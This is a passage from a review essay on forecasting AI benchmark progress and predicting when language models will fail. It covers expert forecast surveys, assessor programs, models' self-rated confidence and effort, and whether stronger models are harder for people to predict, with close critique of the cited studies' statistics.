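| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

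A RE-Bench score of 1 corresponds to the work of human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low by 20 and 13 points, but a forecast of no change would have missed by 47 and 48.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, only a little better than the same baseline, since someone who expected no improvement on o3 would have missed by 9. Some forecasters had expected a high score because developers tune their models for this benchmark, and others because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found both arguments reasonable and couldn't fully explain the shortfall. However, all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of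 them combined to reach the forecast of 88%.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the scale. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* includes a forecast that, by the retrospective's own measure, underestimated GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 by only 8.7%. A reader pointed out that the forecast implied an error rate of about 20% on MMLU, whereas GPT-4's was 13.6%. The forecast was only about six points off, but it predicted nearly 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. Near the top of a benchmark, error rates are often more informative because they show how much work remains for whoever has to check the answers.

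AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were readier than most people to forecast the rapid progress that came in 2025. But long-run optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Even these forecasters, as a group, greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest has since run a second survey, which the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces. Most of the survey's questions can't be scored until 2026 is over.

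### Expert panels and early verdicts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The experts include leading computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first surveys, the median expert expected a FrontierMath record of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The record was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the public's forecast implied a rise of only about nine points in five years.

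A median can hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's expressed uncertainty. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

Benchmark questions are also easier to interpret than broader ones. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers objected that the survey had asked for a different quantity, the share of the panel that would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain the share would be 23% would have given the same answer as one who thought 23% was only the most likely figure.

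The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a survey from November and December 2025, including forecasts of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. For the hardest category, the median expert predicted a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Institute said that this score would count, so the experts' median for 2026 was certain to be too low, and models had already reached the median for 2030.

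The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, the forecast of 14% amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On so short a test, a model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more about one time in six. The earlier models had also solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total AI systems had solved. The forecast was still wrong about the record, but the error is weak evidence of how far the experts had misjudged the underlying ability.

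METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "80% time horizon", the length of software task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

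The same experts gave an even chance that the record would reach 8 hours by 2030. Together, their medians imply that the record would grow 2.3-fold in about eight months and then take up to four more years to grow another 2.4-fold. Many of the experts may expect progress to slow sharply, but the medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no single expert gave both forecasts.

People who check forecasts before their deadlines will find more that are too low than too high. A record can only rise, so one good result can show that a forecast is too low as soon as the day after it's made, but nobody can show that a forecast is too high until the deadline. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, reports that a prediction for 2026 of METR's 50% time horizon, made in mid-January, already looked clearly too low by early March. The results of the 2022 tournament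 and of AI Digest's 2025 survey don't have this bias, because their deadlines had passed.

Some forecasts made by extending a trend have done well. ForecastBench measures how accurately language models predict real-world events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through past scores and estimated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The commentator Nate Silver had recently guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up.

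Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the Institute's summary of the survey. It reports that the panel's median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. Models that have only matched that score don't yet prove this forecast wrong.

### Misjudging the pace and misjudging a system

Underestimating next year's record benchmark score is a different mistake from wrongly predicting what an already available model will do. To forecast the record, the forecaster has to guess not only what a given model will be able to do, but also which models companies will build, how they will train them, and whether anyone will test them and publish the score in time.

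Several of the errors above came from these earlier steps. The MATH forecast of 2021 failed because Google trained a model on mathematical text and published the result on the last possible day. Some of AI Digest's forecasters gave low figures for Cybench because they expected companies to withhold high scores, which might draw attention to their models' ability to attack computer systems. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other recent models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

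Forecasters also have to judge which results will count. The paper behind the 2023 record on MATH included a method that raised accuracy by about 10 points, but Steinhardt couldn't count it because it used training data that the contest did not allow. A forecaster who knew exactly how every model would perform could still have missed the official figure by that much by misjudging the rules.

Conversely, a forecaster can predict a model's overall score perfectly and still know little about its individual answers. Suppose she knows that a model will solve 40% of FrontierMath but not which problems. The best she can do is give each problem a 40% chance. Her average log loss would be 0.67, hardly better than the 0.69 she would get by always saying 50%. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, who were nearly right about ChatGPT's average, were in a similar position.

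Researchers could separate the two mistakes by asking forecasters to predict an existing model's score on a new benchmark before anyone has run the benchmark, and the highest score any model will have reached on it a year later. Forecasters who were accurate about the existing model but too low about the later record would have misjudged only the pace of progress. The contests and panels described here asked mainly about record scores, so their results don't show how well the forecasters understood the models of the time.

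The two mistakes can be hard to tell apart when a new model appears, because a person who is a few months behind the news may be forecasting progress that has already happened. In the first round of the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024. Minerva's score of 50.3% was published close to the deadline for those forecasts, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have given higher forecasts simply because they had heard about it in time.

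## Human judges compared with statistical predictors and with models' self-assessments

Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were poor at predicting which mathematics problems ChatGPT would solve, but this doesn't show that anyone could have done better. Researchers can check this with a statistical program. If the program predicts failures that people miss, the failures follow a pattern that people haven't found. If neither people nor programs do better than chance, the failures may be unpredictable from the information available.

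The second conclusion is always provisional, because errors that look random at first can become predictable once someone discovers a pattern in them, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*. For example, if a model failed whenever a question ran past 200 words, its failures would look random to a person who judged questions by their subject, but a program that counted words would predict all of them.

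A comparison between two predictors is fair only if both have the same information. A program trained on thousands of a model's answers may predict better than a person who has seen none, simply because it had more data.

### How an assessor is trained

Researchers call such a program an assessor. To build one, they run a language model on thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They then represent each question as numbers, such as counts of short word sequences or an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings). A standard statistical method, such as logistic regression, learns which numbers tend to go with right answers. Given a new question, the assessor estimates the probability that the model will answer it correctly. It makes this success prediction without access to the model's answer, as a person would.

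Pacchiardi and colleagues built twelve assessors for each of 41 language models, 492 in all, by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three statistical methods. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions, and tested them on another part and on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of quite different tasks.

The paper scores performance and predictability together because neither is enough alone. A model that always fails is predictable but useless, and a model with high average performance can still be dangerous if nobody knows when it will fail. The paper compares two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and the other makes fewer mistakes overall but at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night.

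Their main measure is the share of all questions that a user can accept without exceeding the error rate they will tolerate. The assessor ranks the questions by the model's estimated chance of success, and the user accepts questions from the top of the ranking for as long as the error rate among them stays within that limit.

Suppose a model would get 75 of 100 questions right. A perfect assessor ranks those 75 above the other 25, so a user who tolerates 20% errors can accept 93 questions, including 18 that the model gets wrong. The user can accept 83 at a tolerance of 10%, and 78 at 5%. A useless assessor spreads the model's errors evenly through the ranking, so about a quarter of whatever the user accepts will be wrong, and the user can accept almost nothing at any of these tolerances.

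Most of the real assessors did about as well as chance, and the best had an AUC near 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, was right about 75% of the time. When up to 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions, but a model that accurate needed only a few of its errors removed to meet this limit. The share fell drastically at a limit of 10%, and it was close to zero for every assessor at limits stricter than 5%. Results were worse still on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs did best.

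Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Carlini's quiz as evidence that people only marginally beat random guessing when they predict GPT-4, although the average log loss on the quiz is worse than the score for answering 50% throughout. They leave a comparison between assessors and people to future work. Their own results could mean that the models' failures have little pattern, or that the pattern is hard to detect from the wording of a question.

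### Predicting success from what a task demands

Good evidence supports the second possibility. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) represented each question by ratings of what it demands instead of by its wording. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, social understanding and five areas of knowledge, each rated from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

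A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing might rate 4 for social understanding and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One of the 18 scales covers the amount of work. A question that sets ten easy sums and requires all ten to be right takes no more mathematical skill than one easy sum, but it gives a model ten chances to make a mistake. Another scale covers how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. A nineteenth rating, for how hard the answer is to guess, distinguishes open questions from multiple-choice ones.

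One simple way to predict failure is to compare a question's ratings with a model's abilities. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict a model's success from the 19 ratings. They compared it with two assessors that worked from the question's text, one using word embeddings and the other a small Llama language model fine-tuned for the task.

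The table gives the average AUC over 15 models, from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

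The ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but their performance dropped less on unfamiliar ones. The drop on new benchmarks came mainly from the reasoning models. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The embedding-based assessor did worse than chance for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.40. Presumably, it had learned to associate certain vocabulary with success on the old benchmarks, and that association was reversed on the new ones.

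The assessor based on ratings was also well calibrated. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

These AUCs are much higher than those of Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessors, but Zhou and colleagues' test was easier. It pooled questions from 20 benchmarks, some far more difficult than others, so part of an assessor's score comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The questions in MMLU-Pro are more alike, so an assessor has to rely on finer differences between them.

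Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figure in the original paper is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not an accuracy. If the 88% is in fact an accuracy, it is good, since always predicting success would have scored 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3.1-405B on the paper's questions.

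Because people can understand and apply the rubrics, the result means that at least some of these models' failures follow from features a person could notice. It is unknown whether people do notice them, because nobody asked people to predict the same answers. The assessor also learned from about 14,500 marked answers for each model, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems after seeing at most one marked answer. Researchers could find out whether people lack the information or the ability to use it by giving them the ratings and a similar record to study.

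In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied a coarser question, which whole tasks suit a model. They used 316 tasks in which a model reads a row of data, about a person for example, and estimates the probability of a fact missing from the row. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between columns of the same dataset, and only 19% was explained by the choice of dataset. The model may therefore predict one column of a medical dataset well and others poorly.

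This is partly because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. When Ren and colleagues measured the model's performance relative to a conventional program trained on the right answers, the dataset explained 53% of the variation. So models are better at some subjects than others, but a user who judges by subject will still often be wrong about how good the predictions are.

Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a user could check without knowing the right answers. One sign was little variation in a model's estimates from row to row, since a model that fails at a task often gives nearly the same estimate for everyone. The distribution of a model's estimates was a strong signal of its performance, while the model's rating of its own skill at the task was comparatively unreliable.

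### Asking a model to predict its own success

Self-ratings are still attractive because they are easy to collect and need no training data. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested them on 1,140 short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked each model to estimate its chance of success on each task, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

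Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

Users can correct for a model's overconfidence more easily than for its failure to distinguish tasks it will solve from tasks it won't. If a model's stated confidence is 90% but it succeeds 60% of the time, a user who knows its record can read "90%" as 60%. But if its stated confidence is 90% both on tasks it solves and on tasks it fails, no such adjustment will show which tasks it will fail.

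In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was profitable on average only when the chance of success was above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only those it could fulfil would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

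All the models still overestimated their chances after eight contracts, despite seeing the result of every contract they accepted. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half and earned more, although it became no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their bad decisions came mainly from the estimates.

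Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better once they have started work. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step.

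Barkan and colleagues also cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and language models each predicted their own scores on questions such as trivia. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as the people's. The study doesn't show whether a person or the model itself would better predict the model's success.

### Effort, ability and confidence

The wording used to ask models for self-assessments may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required, their ability to do it, and how pleasant it was. The researchers treat the ratings only as possible predictors of errors and take no position on whether models experience effort.

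High effort ratings were often a better sign of failure than low confidence, especially on tasks that required reasoning. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, ratings of ability and confidence were more often the best signals. Effort ratings were also less optimistic. Ratings of pleasantness and similar feelings were of little use.

On average, the best rating had an AUC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. This overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results, and the highest of seven noisy scores is partly due to luck. The stronger evidence for effort is that it was so often the best rating across models and tasks.

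These ratings came after the answer, so they are not predictions of success in the sense used for people. In another test on the harder tasks, six models assessed themselves before answering and could decline a question. The table shows the percentage of answered questions they got right.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers confidence, effort and ability first |
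|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Considering effort instead of confidence helped Claude by about 4 points and DeepSeek by about 1. It made almost no difference to three other models, and Llama did slightly worse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the improvements as substantial across all models, which overstates the results. Even in the best case in the table, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions it answered rather than declined.

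The ratings Gemini gave before answering helped predict which answers would be wrong, but Gemini hardly ever declined a question. A user could therefore do better by using the ratings to decide when to rely on Gemini than by leaving that decision to Gemini.

### Experts and models rate the same questions

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between human judgement and models' self-ratings. It contains 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all taken from papers published after March 2025 so that the models would not have seen the results in training. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a group of human experts answered the questions without access to the web. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions in their own subfield.

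Models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and experts got about 20%. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer, the question's difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

The experts' ratings were a good guide to whether their answers were right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Since they were right only about 20% of the time overall, at most a quarter of the questions can have been in the top group. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

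Sehwag and colleagues then sorted the models' answers by the experts' ratings. Models did better on questions that experts had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult. An expert's view of a question was a better guide to whether to trust a model's prediction than the model's own view.

The experts rated how hard the questions were for a person to answer, without trying to predict the models' performance, but their ratings happened to match how hard the questions were for the models too. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. That assumption would have helped people make predictions here, but it misled those who predicted GPT-3.5's performance on school mathematics. The two results are compatible because a question whose answer doesn't follow from anything known before the experiment is hard for every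 predictor, human or not, while a sum that people find difficult may not be especially hard for a language model.

Some of the agreement may also come from the form of the questions. About 40% were multiple choice, and models generally did better on those than on numerical questions. If experts rated multiple-choice questions as easier, their ratings would track the models' accuracy even if they reflected no insight into the science. Comparing ratings with accuracy within each question type would settle this. But the form of the questions was also available to the models, and their own ratings still did not track their accuracy.

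Few other studies compare people directly with another kind of predictor. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, heat maps didn't help people, but a small neural network found a regularity in them that people had missed. Still, people who had watched the system at work, without heat maps, predicted its failures slightly more accurately than the network did. People may therefore have missed that clue without being worse predictors overall.

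None of these studies compares predictions of the same answers by people, an assessor and the model itself, all given the same record to learn from. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Pacchiardi and colleagues have published each model's result on every question. It would need only a few hundred of those questions and a group of people willing to study some of the results and predict the rest.

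### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers who study explanations also use automatic predictors to avoid the cost of recruiting people. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) give a typical example in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They trained two small language models, BERT and BART, to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, they trained others of the same design, called agents, to predict its outputs. One agent saw only the texts, while others also saw explanations, which marked the words or phrases that had most influenced the original model. If an agent with explanations predicted better than the one without them, they counted the difference as a benefit of the explanation.

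The procedure resembles Hase and Bansal's test with students, and it can compare many methods in the time needed to recruit one group of people. Sun and colleagues found that explanations made of phrase pairs helped the agents more than explanations made of single words or word pairs. They did not check this with people, but relied on earlier work that reported a positive correlation between agents' results and people's.

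The correlation may not always hold. An agent can learn from thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's students studied 16 at a time. The agent also has the same architecture as the model it imitates, so it may pick up patterns that a person would miss. An explanation that improves the agent's predictions contains usable information, but people may still be unable to use it, as happened with the heat maps.

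The explanations may also have leaked the model's answers, because the agents saw them during the test as well as in training. Sun and colleagues argue that marking words adds nothing to the text, but which words an explanation method marks can depend on the model's output. If the method marks "not" mainly when the model has answered "contradicts", an agent can learn to infer the answer from the marking.

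Other researchers skip the training and prompt a large language model to act as the reader. The models' answers agreed well with people's in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, where the people followed strict rules, but poorly in the January 2026 study of self-explanations, where people had to guess. A large model may also predict well without using the explanation, so a high score is weak evidence that the explanation helped unless the researchers also test the model with no explanation.

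To be useful, an agent standing in for people has to rank explanations in the same order as they would, but it doesn't have to make the same predictions. Researchers could check this by repeating a human experiment, such as Hase and Bansal's, with agents. But the results from the students in that experiment were too imprecise to rank most of the explanations with any confidence, so an agent could disagree with the students' ranking without being wrong. A useful check would need a much larger human experiment first.

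## Does prediction get worse as systems become more capable?

Forecasts of benchmark scores test whether people can foresee how fast AI systems will improve, not whether the systems become harder to predict as they improve. Yampolskiy argued that they do become harder to predict, and Yudkowsky argued this about their individual moves but not about whether they succeed. Most of the experiments described so far can't settle the question, because they tested one system or several from the same period. A few studies compare weaker systems with stronger ones, but a system's success rate affects the usual prediction scores so much that the results are easy to misread.

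### What a rising success rate does to the scores

Suppose three models succeed on 60%, 90% and 99% of their tasks, and two people predict whether each task will succeed. Ann knows nothing about the models and always predicts success. Ben has some skill and correctly predicts half of the failures, but he also predicts failure for a tenth of the tasks that succeed.

| | 60% success | 90% success | 99% success |
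|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's accuracy | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Ann's AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failures Ann misses, per 1,000 tasks | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| Ben's accuracy | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| Ben's AUC | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failures Ben misses, per 1,000 tasks | 200 | 50 | 5 |
| Share of Ben's warnings that are right | 77% | 36% | 5% |

Ann's accuracy rises from 60% to 99% although she learns nothing. Her average log loss would also improve, from 0.67 to 0.33 and then to 0.06, if she knew each model's success rate and always gave it as her probability. Her AUC stays at 0.5 because her predictions don't distinguish successes from failures.

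Ben is equally good at telling successes from failures throughout, but his score falls relative to Ann's. He beats her by 14 points on the weakest model and loses to her by 9 on the strongest, where 19 of every 20 warnings he gives are false. A colleague who relied on him would probably start ignoring his warnings, even though he still catches half of the failures and Ann catches none.

The same facts support opposite answers, depending on the measure. As models improve, the accuracy of predictions rises, AUC stays the same, and warnings become much less reliable. There are fewer unforeseen failures, which is what most users care about, although each one may do more harm if people have stopped checking.

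A low success rate also makes a model easy to predict. If a model succeeds on only 10% of tasks, anyone who always predicts failure is right 90% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome is least accurate when the model succeeds half the time. As a model improves from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of this rule therefore falls from 90% to 50% and then rises back to 90%. A study that compared a model at 10% with one at 50% would find that capability reduces predictability, and one that compared 50% with 90% would find the reverse.

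Researchers testing whether stronger systems are harder to understand have to hold the success rate fixed, as Kandul and colleagues did for the lunar lander, or use a measure like AUC, on which people can't score higher just by knowing the success rate. AUC only partly solves the problem, because scores also rise when some tasks are obviously harder than others.

### What people infer from one answer

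*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) bears most directly on this question. Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every question, so users try a few and guess from the results where else it will succeed. The paper calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. The function takes a question x′ that a person has seen the model answer and gives the person's belief b that the model will answer another question, x, correctly.

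A more capable model can give worse results if people misjudge what it can do. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may sensibly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the second model equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will get everything right, because the user will ask it only arithmetic questions.

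To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. They can't learn anything about arithmetic from a right answer about a television sitcom, for example. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a program to recognise pairs likely to change people's beliefs, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

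The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018. On 492 new pairs, its predictions of whether people's beliefs would change had an AUC of 0.81. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. GPT-4, given ten examples in its prompt but no special training, reached only 0.64. People's revisions evidently follow patterns that a program can learn from the wording of the questions. But the 0.81 measures how well BERT predicts whether people will change their minds, not how well people predict a model.

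BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. Over random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance that an answer to one would change beliefs about the other was 46% for a wrong answer and 32% for a right one. In one pair, a right answer to a simple question about colours would probably not change beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to. Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model predicts this pattern.

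Some of the survey's examples show how these inferences fail. Given a description of household spending, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, correctly calculated what share of extra income people would spend. Participants who saw this raised their estimates of the chance that it would solve an arithmetic problem with a few small numbers and brackets, which it got wrong. The model also correctly tracked one football player's position as teammates swapped places, but failed on an almost identical question about another player.

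### Did people misjudge GPT-4 more than weaker models?

Vafa and colleagues next asked which models behave as people expect. They scored each belief with a formula that can give the model's wrong answers more weight than its right ones. The score is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A belief of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.2α if it is wrong. They averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so a perfect predictor gets 1.

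The weight α reflects how cautious the user is. If the user gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one, using the model is a net gain on average only when its chance of success exceeds α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The table gives the scores of six of the eight models at these two thresholds. The last column is one minus the 99% score, for a reason explained below.

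| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold | Average belief in wrong answers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 | 61% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 | 61% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.386 | 61% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 | 62% |

GPT-4 has the best score when mistakes matter little and the worst when they matter a lot. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model may do worse on the questions people choose to give it when mistakes matter a lot.

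The figures support a much weaker conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average of 1 − b over the wrong answers, where b is the chance people gave an answer of being right. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people gave its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, on average, and Alpaca's 0.392 means about 61%. The best and worst models differ by only a little over one percentage point in this average.

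The high score at the 50% threshold is no better evidence that people understood GPT-4. Together, the scores at different thresholds imply that GPT-4 answered about 76% of the questions correctly and Alpaca about a third. Someone who gave every answer from every model a 62% chance of being right would have scored 0.56 on GPT-4 and 0.46 on Alpaca, almost exactly the published figures. GPT-4's score was higher mainly because it was right more often, the same advantage Ann has in the first table. The scores also imply that people on average gave GPT-4's right answers about a 63% chance of being correct, practically the same as they gave its wrong ones.

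By these numbers, people greatly overestimated Alpaca, which they expected to be right about 61% of the time, and underestimated GPT-4, which is nearly the opposite of having false confidence in the larger model.

Sampling error could account for some of the 1.3-point gap. The researchers scored each model on 500 pairs of questions, which would include about 120 wrong answers from GPT-4. If the beliefs about individual answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 1.6 points. However, the scores at the 99% threshold fall fairly steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, so the effect may be real. If so, it would be because a more accurate model gets the first question right more often, which raises people's estimates for the second question, including when the model is about to get it wrong.

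BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers filled in the new belief with the survey averages for right and wrong answers, so these are also not beliefs that people stated about GPT-4 or Alpaca. An average can't reflect everything a person notices about a particular question, such as how hard it looks, so the near-identical beliefs about right and wrong answers may come from this step rather than from people. Real users usually know which model they are using. Somebody who had heard of GPT-4 would start from a higher estimate than somebody judging an unnamed model, and would revise it over more than one answer.

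The scoring formula is also a problem for the claim about high stakes. A user with a 99% threshold wouldn't hand over a question if they thought the system had only a 62% chance of answering correctly. A wrong answer there would do no harm, but the formula still deducts points for it. Measuring the danger would require counting the wrong answers for which the user's belief passed 99%, and that count can't be worked out from an average.

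The paper also reports scores for thresholds of 90% and 95%, but those scores fit the formula only if the true thresholds were about 95% and 98%. A second analysis in the paper, based on log loss, uses these values and finds the same pattern. GPT-4 is the best model at 95% and loses its lead only at higher thresholds. So even if the beliefs are real, the reversal applies only to users who insist on near-certainty.

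The paper's comparison of language models with people may be more informative, since it uses participants' stated beliefs. Vafa and colleagues collected answers to school chemistry and logic questions from 15 people and from language models. Participants saw one answer and predicted whether the same person or model would get another question right, without knowing which answers came from people. People were right more often when participants were more confident in them, but this link was less clear for language models. The test is small, with 585 pairs from two tasks, but its result is consistent with Kandul and colleagues' finding that an AI can be harder to predict than a person. It doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

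### Whether errors follow human difficulty

People who know little about a model can still predict it well if it fails on the tasks they find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether models' failures match what people find hard more or less closely as models improve. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The smallest has 350 million parameters, and the most advanced is the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

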